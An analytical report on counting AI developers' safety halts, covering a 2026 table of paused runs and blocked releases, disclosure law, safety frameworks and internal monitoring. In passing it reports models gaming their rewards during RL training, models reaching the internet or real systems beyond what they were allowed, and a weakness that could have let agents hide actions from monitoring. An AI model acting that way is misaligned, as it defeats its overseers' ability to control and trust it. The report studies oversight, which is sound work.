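| 31 August, Anthropic | Anthropic | RL training of Mythos Preview | Model was gaming its rewards | Three days' training discarded in February | Yes |
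| 31 August, Anthropic | Anthropic | Changes to RL environments | Faults outpaced checks | About a month from April | Yes |
| 31 August, Anthropic | Anthropic | Most new product features | To strengthen security | Until early summer for most teams | Mostly |
| 31 August, Anthropic | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations | Unauthorised access to real systems | Not given | Yes |
| 31 August, Anthropic | Anthropic | Internal cyber evaluations | Same incidents | Brief | Yes |
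| 31 August, Anthropic | Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Same incidents | Several weeks | Mostly |
| 15 September, Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | Release of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | Unclear |
| By 25 September, OpenAI | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for the most capable models | Model gained limited internet access | 11 days | Yes, on 1 October |
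| 28 September, Wall Street Journal | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Open-ended | Unclear |
| 26 October, Anthropic's prospectus | Anthropic | Pretraining of the next model | Security of weights, and later alignment too | At least six weeks | Planned for January |
| 30 November, Amodei | Anthropic | General release of some advanced models | Misuse detection needs to improve | Open-ended | Not by 30 November |
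| *Doubtful:* 14 August, Anthropic | Anthropic | Release of Model 2 | None known | Open-ended | No plans to release |
| *Doubtful:* by October, press | Google | Release of Gemini 3.5 Pro | None known | Apparently permanent | No |
| *Doubtful:* date unclear | Anthropic | Availability of Claude Fable 5 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, after an arrangement with the government |

Developers seem to have disclosed 16 of the 17 clear cases themselves, either by choice or, in Anthropic's prospectus, because they had to. A newspaper first reported the other case, GPT-6.1 Astra. The count omits any halt that a company kept quiet about and no journalist discovered.

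### Three ways to count them

The simplest method counts announcements, meaning dates on which the public first heard about at least one of the halts. Anthropic's post of 31 August counts once, although it disclosed six halts. The second method counts decisions, one for each row of the table. The third counts activities, so a decision that stopped training, evaluation and the running of models counts three times. All three totals exclude the doubtful cases.

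| Developer | Announcements | Decisions | Activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Meta | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **10** | **17** | **21** |

OpenAI has disclosed the most halts when they are counted by announcement or by activity, and Anthropic has disclosed the most when they are counted by decision. Anthropic's count of decisions is high because its August post described many narrow halts separately. OpenAI's count of activities is high because two of its decisions, about Astra in August and about its most capable models in September, each covered three kinds of work.

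Small changes to the counting rules would alter these results. If only developers' own announcements counted, GPT-6.1 Astra would be excluded and the two companies would tie at four. If Anthropic's internal and external evaluation pauses counted as one decision, and its pause on new features didn't count as a safety halt, the companies would tie at seven. Some of OpenAI's halts also overlap, since the two-week pause in RL training included some of Astra's training. Including the doubtful cases would give Anthropic two more decisions and add Google to the list with one.

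Counting only blocked releases would give OpenAI two, Anthropic two and Meta one. Treating the pretraining delay as a blocked release, as the headlines did, would put Anthropic ahead. Whichever method is used, a decision to discard three days of training counts as much as one to hold back a model for four months, so it would be unwise to rank the companies' safety cultures by these totals.

### What the law requires

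The main laws for developers of advanced AI deal with safety frameworks, releases and serious incidents. Those in California, New York and the EU don't specifically require a developer to announce a halt, though another disclosure may reveal one.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

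A blocked release can easily go unreported under these rules, because developers must write a release report only for models they release. In an incident report, they must explain what happened and why it qualifies, but not what they stopped in response. Incidents are also defined narrowly, mostly as events that cause actual harm, with an exception for some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The public can't obtain individual incident reports through a records request, so an outsider couldn't use them to build a table like the one above.

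The duty to follow a published framework could matter more. If a developer's framework promised to stop training at a certain level of risk, California could penalise it for continuing. But developers write their own frameworks. Axios notes that Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, then withdrew the promise in February 2026. Anthropic also wrote a compliance framework for SB 53, separate from its main safety policy. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, takes this as a sign that a company may submit one document to comply with the law and use another in practice.

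New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). As amended, it resembles California's law, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315, and a full list of developers' duties would require checking its terms separately.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to covering halts. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Signatories agree not to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model if its risks are unacceptable. Before release, they must send the EU's AI Office a report justifying the decision to proceed. After a serious incident, they must tell the Office what they have done or intend to do about it, which would normally include any halt. The Office could therefore learn of some halts that the public doesn't, since developers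 have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where necessary. A developer that cancels a risky training run before anything goes wrong may not have to report it.

Anthropic disclosed one halt in the table under US securities law, which requires companies that sell shares to the public to describe the main risks to investors in a prospectus. As Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, said that the company had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month. The public could have read about the delay five weeks before Amodei's essay. Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside the company can check the original November date, but accepts that something was probably postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The law requires such disclosure only from companies that sell shares to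 the public, and only when a halt is important enough to affect investors.

### What developers have promised

OpenAI has promised to slow or stop development or deployment when it can't make a system safe enough. It later said it had acted on this promise with the RL pause after the Hugging Face incident. The promise doesn't require OpenAI to tell the public each time it slows or stops work.

Outside evaluators could learn about halts that a company doesn't announce. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities and proposed, among other things, that companies take in "embedded evaluators" with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own and OpenAI followed. By late November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. An embedded evaluator could look at the original schedule for a training run and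 confirm that the company had moved it.

Outside evaluators still seem to lack full access. thezvi thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are doing useful work with evaluators but aren't giving them all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic from August to October, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to Tech Trenches. At OpenAI, METR and another group, Redwood Research, found several new weaknesses in internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the Straits Times reported that the reviewers hadn't verified this.

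In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor could ask for a company's record of halts, depending on what the company hired the auditor to examine.

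Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use the model to make later ones more capable. Safety research is exempt. The table leaves out this wait because it is a standing rule, but a company that counted each use as a halt could add one with almost every new model. Tech Trenches objects that Amodei doesn't say in his essay whether anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log. Amodei describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

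Amodei wants Congress to go further. His proposal would require developers to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model, began using one internally, or prepared to release one. They would also have to report serious incidents, and regulators could block training or release. Depending on how lawmakers wrote the rules, regulators might then have a list of the training runs developers had started, and could ask what happened to any that never led to a release.

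## Would counts of paused training runs or blocked releases be usable?

Such counts would be a poor way to rank AI developers. Public halts are few and vary widely in size, and developers mostly decide for themselves what would require one. Inside a company, small halts are probably common enough to be worth studying, provided someone also records the times when nobody stopped.

### The case for counting

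Halting work costs a developer far more than stating its values. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that its new monitoring needed roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

A developer that stops may also lose ground to its rivals. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, in February, one of its executives told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A company that pauses even though it believes it could fall behind gives fairly good evidence of its priorities.

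A developer's public statements are weaker evidence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had seven outside experts grade nine developers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It concluded that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were more reassuring in public than their companies' conduct justified, which made stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the option of a pause, but only if their rivals stopped too. Such an endorsement doesn't require a developer to stop any work until its rivals agree.

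OpenAI gave something up by pausing for two weeks in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign.

A count of zero could be useful too. If a developer has never delayed anything despite repeated alarming test results, outsiders can reasonably ask what result would make it stop. The institute had a similar worry about xAI because it found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release.

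### What company ratings ask

None of the 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index is a count of halts. The institute's survey of companies comes closer, but it covers their ability to stop rather than how often they do. Companies tick the emergency measures they have in place, such as being able to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours or having run a live drill in the past year.

Five of the nine companies returned the 2026 survey. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, ticked all five emergency measures, though it got a D- overall and had no published safety framework. Anthropic referred the institute to its policies. OpenAI described its measures in its own words and mentioned one occasion in 2025 when it used them to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. The question didn't require companies to give a number. The Construction Industry Institute's interviews about observation programs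 had the same problem.

An earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked whether companies had a written policy of telling an outside authority when a model exceeded the risk level that bars release, even if they didn't plan to release it. OpenAI and xAI had no such policy. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) had to tell a regulator but not the public. With policies like these, a public count would mostly include the blocked releases that developers chose to reveal.

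If the institute asked for the number of halts next time, each company would choose how to count them, and its answer would affect its grade. For 2026, OpenAI could defend an answer of seven or 11, depending on whether it counted decisions or the activities they stopped.

### Size, incidents and the run that never began

Halts differ greatly in size, so each one could be weighted by multiplying its length by the share of the company's computing it affected. A developer that paused 5 percent of its computing for 100 days and one that paused half of it for ten days would both score five days, the equivalent of pausing all computing for that long. The actual loss would still depend on whether the processors sat idle or took on other work.

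A longer halt isn't necessarily a better one either. Toner argued that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, and that this was different from a fixed delay. If halts were scored by length, a company that took three months to fix its test environment would outscore one that fixed the same fault in two weeks.

Many halts also follow a failure. In about eight of the 17 clear cases in the last section, the developer stopped after a model had got around its restrictions or reached systems it shouldn't have. If OpenAI and Anthropic had secured their test environments better in the spring, they would have had less to stop in the summer. So a rise in halts may mean that a company has become more careful, that its models have become harder to contain, or both.

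Governments can also stop work. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June, citing national security. A count of Anthropic's halts should exclude this suspension because Anthropic didn't choose it.

The most careful developer may have no halts to count, because it rejects risky training runs before they start. Suppose two companies each consider four risky runs. One rejects two at the planning stage and completes the others. The other starts all four and stops two after alarming results. The second company has two halts to announce and the first has none, although both completed two runs and the first took fewer risks. The count also depends on the original schedule. Anthropic's postponed pretraining run counts as a halt because the company had planned to start in November. If it had planned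 on January from the beginning, for the same reasons, there would have been nothing to report.

### Framework triggers as a denominator

The obvious denominator for these counts is the number of times a developer's own safety framework called for a halt. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 frameworks that developers had published by December 2025. Nine included conditions for halting a release, eight included conditions for halting development, and six included both. Cohere's included neither, so this measure could never show Cohere failing to halt when its framework called for it.

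The conditions also differ in how easily an outsider could check them. Before releasing a model, xAI required it to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on a biology and chemistry benchmark. Anyone with the results could tell whether the model had passed. But a clear limit can be lenient. xAI also accepted any model that was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Naver, a South Korean company, set the condition that it should deploy a system only if safeguards "have proven effective in mitigating risks", which is harder to check.

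Most frameworks call for a halt only when a model develops a dangerous capability before the safeguards are ready. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stricter protections for its relevant models, mainly against chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic, 2026). It hadn't settled whether the models had definitely crossed the threshold, but it didn't need to stop because it could put the protections in place. An ideal developer would therefore reach many thresholds and rarely have to halt.

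The following invented example compares two developers, each with ten models that reach a threshold.

| | Prepared developer | Unprepared developer |
|---|---|---|
| Models that reach a threshold | 10 | 10 |
| Safeguards ready in time | 9 | 4 |
| Framework calls for a halt | 1 | 6 |
| Halts that happen | 1 | 4 |
| Share of required halts that happen | 100% | 67% |
| Models that go ahead without adequate safeguards | 0 | 2 |

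By the raw count, the unprepared developer looks four times as careful. The ratio corrects this, but only if both developers test their models equally well. A developer that tests badly will find fewer dangerous capabilities, so its framework will require fewer halts. Only seven of the 12 frameworks included a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities during tests. Developers that try to do this can still fall short. In an October 2024 review of its first year under its policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, though it thought it had probably not missed much.

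### How would Astra score?

GPT-6 Astra is probably the best public test of this denominator. For models at the Critical level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI decided it couldn't rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security controls. Other work with the model continued. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, based partly on an assessment in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the underlying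 computer. The company planned to limit the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers at first.

This halt is better evidence for a count than most halts because it followed a test result and Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Axios said it could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risk.

But it is hard to say whether OpenAI did what its framework required. If it had specified adequate controls by 7 August, it could reasonably continue any work that met them; otherwise, all development of Astra should have stopped. On 18 August the company wrote that it had defined stronger security requirements over the "subsequent weeks", so it is unclear how complete they were at the start. Anyone scoring the case would have to choose a date for the trigger and decide what counts as a halt.

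| Trigger | What qualifies as a halt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August, Critical level possible | Stopping some of the work | 1 out of 1 |
| 7 August, Critical level possible | Stopping all development | 0 out of 1 |
| 1 September, Critical level confirmed | Restricting the release | 1 out of 1 |
| 1 September, Critical level confirmed | Blocking the release | 0 out of 1 |
| 1 September, Critical level confirmed | Only a halt that the rule still required | None required, if the safeguards were adequate |

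The last row seems closest to how a release is meant to work under the framework, but it leaves the most to OpenAI's judgment. The company reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for its previous model. The framework's standard is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and an outsider can't tell from these figures whether 91.5 percent is enough.

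The same people also determine both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision on release. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the group.

Even with perfect scoring, Astra would add only one case, because it is the first model OpenAI has placed at the Critical level. A ratio based on one or two triggers would mostly reflect chance.

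### Changing the rules

A developer can also change its score by rewriting its framework. Anthropic's February 2026 change is the clearest example, although the company didn't make it to improve a score.

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is Anthropic's safety framework. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy tied levels of capability to the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. Under version 2.2, if a model still in pretraining turned out to need stronger security than Anthropic had, the company would pause training until the security was in place, regardless of what other developers were doing.

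Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, made the promise depend on competitors. It applies to "highly capable" models, originally defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
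| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To delay as needed until its own safety is at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table leaves out a close race against careless rivals, when a company would feel the most pressure to continue. Anthropic is free to pause in that case but hasn't promised to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" even outside the listed situations.

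Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, those others would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field.

In a post on the new version, Anthropic added that thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

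The company's other reasons were an "anti-regulatory political climate" and the difficulty of meeting the highest standards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found protection against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

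In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Commenters in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion, argued over how firm an earlier text's promise to delay AI development "if needed" had been. One admitted that the text didn't explicitly mention a unilateral pause, but thought it would be odd to read it as excusing a company whenever others carried on. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index complained of a "moving goalpost" across the industry, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

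Suppose a developer gets five alarming test results in a year and halts once. Its rules called for a halt each time, so it scores 20 percent. If it then adopts rules under which four of the five results don't count because a rival is close behind, it scores 100 percent with the same test results and single halt.

Smaller edits have similar effects. Anthropic revised at least one threshold in each of April, May and July 2026. The July change concerned models that speed up AI research. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its former pace for other reasons, but AI tools doubled it, restoring the original pace. Under the July wording, this wouldn't cross the threshold because overall progress hasn't accelerated, although a measure of the tools' own contribution would show a doubling. Anthropic's reason is sensible, since the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement, but the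 revision still rules out some possible triggers.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, just as Astra approached the highest level. The new version could well be stricter, but ratios from before and after the rewrite wouldn't be comparable.

Anthropic published its changes and its reasons for them. It pointed out that it could have defined its future safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, but thought this would violate the spirit of the policy. A company that did define its safeguards that loosely would keep a perfect score and attract much less criticism. A rating based on framework triggers would therefore penalize ambitious promises and reward vague ones.

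An outside body could limit the problem by scoring each model twice, against the framework in force when its training began and against a fixed set of thresholds for all developers. Developers would then no longer control the denominator. But Anthropic's trouble with biological tests suggests that agreeing on those thresholds would be difficult even for experts with full access to the models.

### Ways to game a count of AI halts

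The table lists five ways a developer could distort a count without working any more or less safely. Nobody appears to have shown that a developer has deliberately used any of them, so all the examples are hypothetical.

| Method | Hypothetical example | Nearest real evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling a delay | Faulty chips stop a run, and the company announces a safety pause | None known |
| Announcing a date in order to postpone it | A company expects a model in May, promises it for March, then announces a two-month safety delay | None known |
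| Pausing something minor | A company stops a small experiment and announces that it has "paused training" | Partial halts are common, and OpenAI disclosed the details of its own |
| Leaving halts unrecorded | A team stops a run overnight, fixes the fault and tells nobody | Late disclosure, with no sign of an intention to hide anything |
| Counting automatic pauses | A company adds up every task that its monitoring software interrupts | None known |

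Relabelling would be hard to detect because technical and safety reasons overlap. Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was gaming its rewards. That is a safety problem, because the model might cheat in more dangerous ways later, and also a commercial one, because customers don't want a model that cheats. Anthropic could honestly have given either reason for the decision.

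Delays are hard to measure for a different reason. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra, the model had no clear release date, so outsiders couldn't tell how much this delayed its release. If a rating gave credit for postponements, developers would have a reason to publish release dates, and to set them early so they could postpone them later.

The word "paused" can also describe very different situations. OpenAI could truthfully have said it was holding back training both on 18 August, when its largest planned run was on hold, and on 1 September, when only smaller runs were still on hold. It explained which runs it meant, but the two situations would look the same in a count.

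A developer may want to raise or lower the count depending on who will see it. A regulator might see a halt as a sign of care, while an investor might see delay or a model out of control. A company could publicize the halts that make it look responsible and keep quiet about those that reveal a security failure. Anthropic disclosed its February halt six months late, but the disclosure laws gave it little reason to do so sooner.

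### Using the count inside a company

A company's own records are more promising because they contain many more events. Since August 2026, OpenAI has monitored all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for its stronger models. If the monitoring software detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

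This rule calls for a halt after each alert that the teams can't dismiss in time, so the number of those alerts can serve as the denominator for a count of halts. OpenAI hasn't published its figures, so the following ones are invented.

| One quarter | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Highest-priority alerts | 400 |
| Dismissed as false alarms within 30 minutes | 300 |
| Not dismissed in time | 100 |
| Activity paused | 80 |
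| Activity continued | 20 |

The teams followed the rule in 80 percent of the cases where it applied, and managers could look into the other 20 percent. Perhaps the teams were about to finish an investigation, or nobody wanted to interrupt an expensive run. With 100 cases a quarter, the company could also compare teams or check whether people pause less often when a deadline is close.

The 300 dismissed alerts need checking too, since a tired engineer may dismiss a real one. Suppose an independent reviewer rechecked a random sample of 60 and found three real violations. That would suggest about 15 among all 300, but the sample is small, so the true number could plausibly be from 3 to about 42.

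Neither check would find violations that the software missed. The company could estimate how many it misses by having staff stage harmless violations without telling the teams on duty. If the software caught 45 out of 50 and the teams halted work on 40 of those, 80 percent of the staged violations would have led to a halt. The software would have missed five, and the teams would have failed to act on another five. Staged violations may be easier to spot than real ones, so the 80 percent figure would probably be too high.

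The number of alerts by itself would be as ambiguous as a stop-work count. Before August, OpenAI's monitoring didn't cover every run that used tools, so a later rise could reflect wider coverage. The company also monitors tasks that customers give Astra, and has warned that the monitoring software will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. It hopes that future models will behave well enough never to trigger the software. But a quarter without alerts could mean either that the models had become safer or that the software had stopped detecting what they did. The second possibility is realistic, since outside reviewers had found a weakness that could have let OpenAI's agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.

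Counts of paused training runs or blocked releases would be most useful if the company kept them out of bonuses and public rankings. Teams could dismiss alerts more quickly if they were under pressure to show few halts, or make the alerting software more sensitive and pause trivial work if they were under pressure to show many.

Staff reports could also provide cases. Anthropic's policy lets employees report possible breaches anonymously, and requires quarterly updates to the board about these reports, whether or not they turn out to be right. A company could record how many reports included a request to stop something, and what happened next. Such requests would be closer to stop-work authority than most of the public halts, which managers ordered.

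Knowing about staff departures would also help an outsider interpret a public halt. Axios noted in its report on the August pause that OpenAI had recently lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other people who had led safety-related work. An observer who counted only the pause would have missed these departures, though they don't prove that anything was wrong, since people leave jobs for many reasons.

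### What a record of each halt should contain

A standard record of each halt would let outsiders compare halts even if nobody publishes a total. The table lists eight suggested entries, filled in for Astra from OpenAI's statements. The last column is an inference about who could check each entry, either from computing logs or as an embedded evaluator.

| Entry | Public information about Astra | Who could confirm it |
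|---|---|---|
| What stopped and what continued | "A significant number" of workloads stopped and some training continued, with no totals | Computing logs |
| When somebody noticed the danger, and when work stopped and restarted | OpenAI reached its conclusion on 6 August and announced the pauses on 7 August, with few restart dates | Logs for the stop and restart, an evaluator for the rest |
| Evidence behind the decision | Evaluations and expert assessments of cyber capabilities | An evaluator |
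| Framework rule and version | Preparedness Framework, Critical level | Anyone, if old versions stay public |
| Who raised the concern and who decided | Not published | An evaluator, in private interviews |
| Schedule before the halt | Not published | An evaluator, from dated plans |
| What changed before work restarted | Stronger isolation, monitoring and alignment training | Logs in part, an evaluator by testing the changes |
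| Computing left idle or moved to other work | Not published | Logs |

Computing logs are most useful for confirming that something stopped. They can show when a run ended, how many processors it had been using, and whether those processors then sat idle or took on another run. This would expose a company that announced a pause but continued the same training under another name, as long as the logs covered all its computing. Logs from one data center wouldn't be enough, because a company may rent processors from several suppliers.

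Logs can't show why a training run stopped, because a hardware fault, a budget cut and a safety decision may all look the same in them. They also can't show what the company would have done otherwise. This matters most for postponed runs, since a run that never started leaves no log.

An embedded evaluator could fill some of these gaps. After confirming the original start date of a postponed run, the evaluator could ask engineers whether the chips and data would have been ready by then. If not, the safety reason may still be true, but the company gave up little by halting. The evaluator can't be certain of managers' motives, and managers often have several reasons for a decision. Companies may also withhold the most useful documents to protect trade secrets.

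Anthropic's policy already includes parts of such a system. The company aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems. Every three to six months, it must publish a risk report that discusses noteworthy departures from its safety practices. It will also pay for an outside review about once a year, but that review covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were good. None of these measures requires a list of halts, though the risk reports would be a natural place for one.

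Even a complete list of paused runs and blocked releases would leave out the occasions when work should have stopped and didn't. To find those, an evaluator would have to start from warning signs instead of stoppages, for example by choosing 20 alarming test results at random and tracing what the company did after each. The company would have to hand over every result, including those from models it never released, and the evaluator would need enough expertise to challenge decisions to continue.
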